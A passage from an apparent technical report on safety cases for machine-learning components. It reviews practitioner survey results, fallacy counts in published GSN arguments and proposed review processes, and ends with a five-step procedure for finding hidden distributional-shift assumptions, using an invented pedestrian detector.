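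All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt part of an argument, and nine had used checklists. Only five described a review that checks, at each reasoning step, whether the supporting claims justify the conclusion. This kind of review is the most likely to expose a premise hidden in the arrow from a test report to a goal. The true number may be higher, since the questions were open and participants could have left out methods they used.

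One participant's organisation had produced safety cases for several releases of a product before it tried defeaters. Its first attempt revealed about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, around 12 of which were hard to fix. This is only one person's account, but it shows that an argument can go through several releases with serious gaps.

Quantitative methods were much less popular. Two participants had used one on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of them. They doubted that the results were trustworthy and that anyone could choose the input numbers reliably. These methods also take considerable work. Diemert and colleagues cite one that needs four numbers for each node at the bottom of an argument and three for each node above, so an industrial argument with about 500 nodes would require at least 1,500 numbers. Extra work was a barrier to assessing confidence for 13 participants,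 and inadequate guidance was a barrier for 12.

The sample is too small and too closely connected to the researchers to represent all practitioners. The study also records only which methods people use, not how many unsupported premises those methods catch.

### Counts of flaws in published safety cases

There appears to be no published count of unsupported assumptions in safety cases. The closest dates from 2006 and counts fallacies. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers read three published safety cases independently and then agree on a list of flaws:

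- 29 in a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace
- 14 in a preliminary case for managing European airspace as a whole
- 2 in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

For both airspace cases, the reviewers read only GSN diagrams, which filled nine pages in the first case and two in the second. A common flaw in the first was evidence that did not support the claim directly above it. For example, part of the support for the claim that flight-crew training was valid was evidence that someone had specified the training.

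The totals depend heavily on the reviewers. Only 4 of the 29 flaws in the first case appeared on both reviewers' lists, partly because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated error after the first few instances. A single reviewer could easily miss a distributional premise too.

These figures cannot be converted into a rate of unsupported assumptions, because GSN permits an assumption without support and a reviewer looking for fallacies might accept it. None of the three cases was about machine learning. The resulting list of fallacies includes "unrepresentative sample", but the reviewers recorded no flaw of that type in the three cases.

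Two other sources confirm that the problem exists but do not measure it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters from six safety arguments. Its categories include data drift and gaps in training data, but it gives no frequencies. *Safety Case Development* notes that industrial safety cases often depend on a few key people who know the assumptions behind design decisions, and that this knowledge is missing from the written case or has an unclear role in it.

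Researchers could do a direct count by taking published GSN arguments for machine-learning components and listing every link from test data to a claim about operation. For each one, at least two reviewers would record where the premise is and whether it has evidence.

### Better process or new structures

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) argues that a better process would improve safety cases more than new notations or tools. The process should address confirmation bias, arguments written after the design is complete, and safety cases that exist only as paperwork. An official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was essentially a paperwork exercise and had missed the key dangers.

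In the proposed method, authors write one level of the argument and then look for reasons it might be wrong. They can respond to each challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an operational argument, or planning monitoring. They carry out the response before writing the next level. Independent reviewers examine the argument at suitable stages, and the team keeps it up to date throughout the system's life.

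For the invented detector, the people writing the safety argument would connect the test report to the 2% goal, then ask why the result might not hold on the road. If they did not know the traffic mix, they could commission a traffic count to support a confidence argument and plan monitoring after release. If the count showed 60% of traffic by day, they would have to improve the detector or restrict the car's use while the design could still change.

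Hawkins has demonstrated the method only on a simplified infusion pump, and independent developers have not yet tried it. For safety cases in general, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found very little research on whether they improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort.

The method also uses assurance claim points, operational claim points and GSN's symbols for challenges, which are all later additions to core GSN. These extensions make the case against new notation more convincing than it would have been before they existed.

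New structures can also help people remember what they have found. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater, based on 16 criteria that they derived from 46 papers and their own experience. A card includes the underlying assumptions, the conditions in which the defeater applies, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt a review. For a later team, a card about the traffic mix could record that the count took place in June and needs repeating in winter. The proposal has two case studies but no user studies yet, and it adds paperwork in a field where many practitioners already complain about the workload.

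Argument patterns have a different advantage, because they raise questions that an author might not think of. An author told only to look for challenges may never consider wrong test labels, whereas the Fraunhofer structure has a separate term for them. But authors can complete a pattern mechanically, and few published patterns prompt them to consider how often each condition occurs. Hawkins's process therefore seems the better place to start for the distributional premise, and authors can record the answer in a claim point or goal.

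An experiment could test this judgement by having two groups review the same flawed diagram, one using Hawkins's challenge step and the other using a pattern that includes a question about the traffic mix. If 40% of one group and 70% of the other found the missing premise, about 40 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A review procedure

A reviewer can check any GSN argument for the distributional premise in five steps. The examples use the invented detector.

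1. Find every link from test data to a claim about operation. Start at each solution that cites test results and follow the arrows upwards until the goals stop describing the test set and start describing the road. In the barest diagram, this happens on the arrow from the test report to the 2% goal.

2. Write out what has to be true for each kind of shift, including how much change the claim can tolerate:
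   - Covariate shift: more than eight-ninths of pedestrians on the road appear by day, and neither daytime nor night-time pedestrians are harder to detect than those in the test.
   - Label shift: the car encounters no more pedestrians per hour than the hazard analysis assumed. This matters if the safety target limits misses per hour.
   - Concept shift: the test labels and the safety requirement use the same definition of "pedestrian", including the same rule for scooter riders.

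3. Locate each statement in the argument. Check the goals, context nodes, assumption nodes, confidence arguments and other modules, and record the statement as missing if none of them contains it. If a node says "representative", ask whether the word refers to the range of conditions or to their proportions.

4. Ask for the evidence, even if the statement is in an assumption node. The evidence should come from outside the test data and have a date, a place and a sample size. Ask which result would have shown the statement to be false. A traffic count with 60% of pedestrians by day disproves the first statement in step 2, whereas a report that the test set includes both day and night could not have done so.

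5. Ask what happens if the statement is false. Estimate how far the error rate would rise, how soon someone would notice, who could respond and how much harm would occur in the meantime. With 60% of pedestrians by day, the miss rate is 4.6%, and without a check on the traffic mix the first sign of trouble might be a collision.
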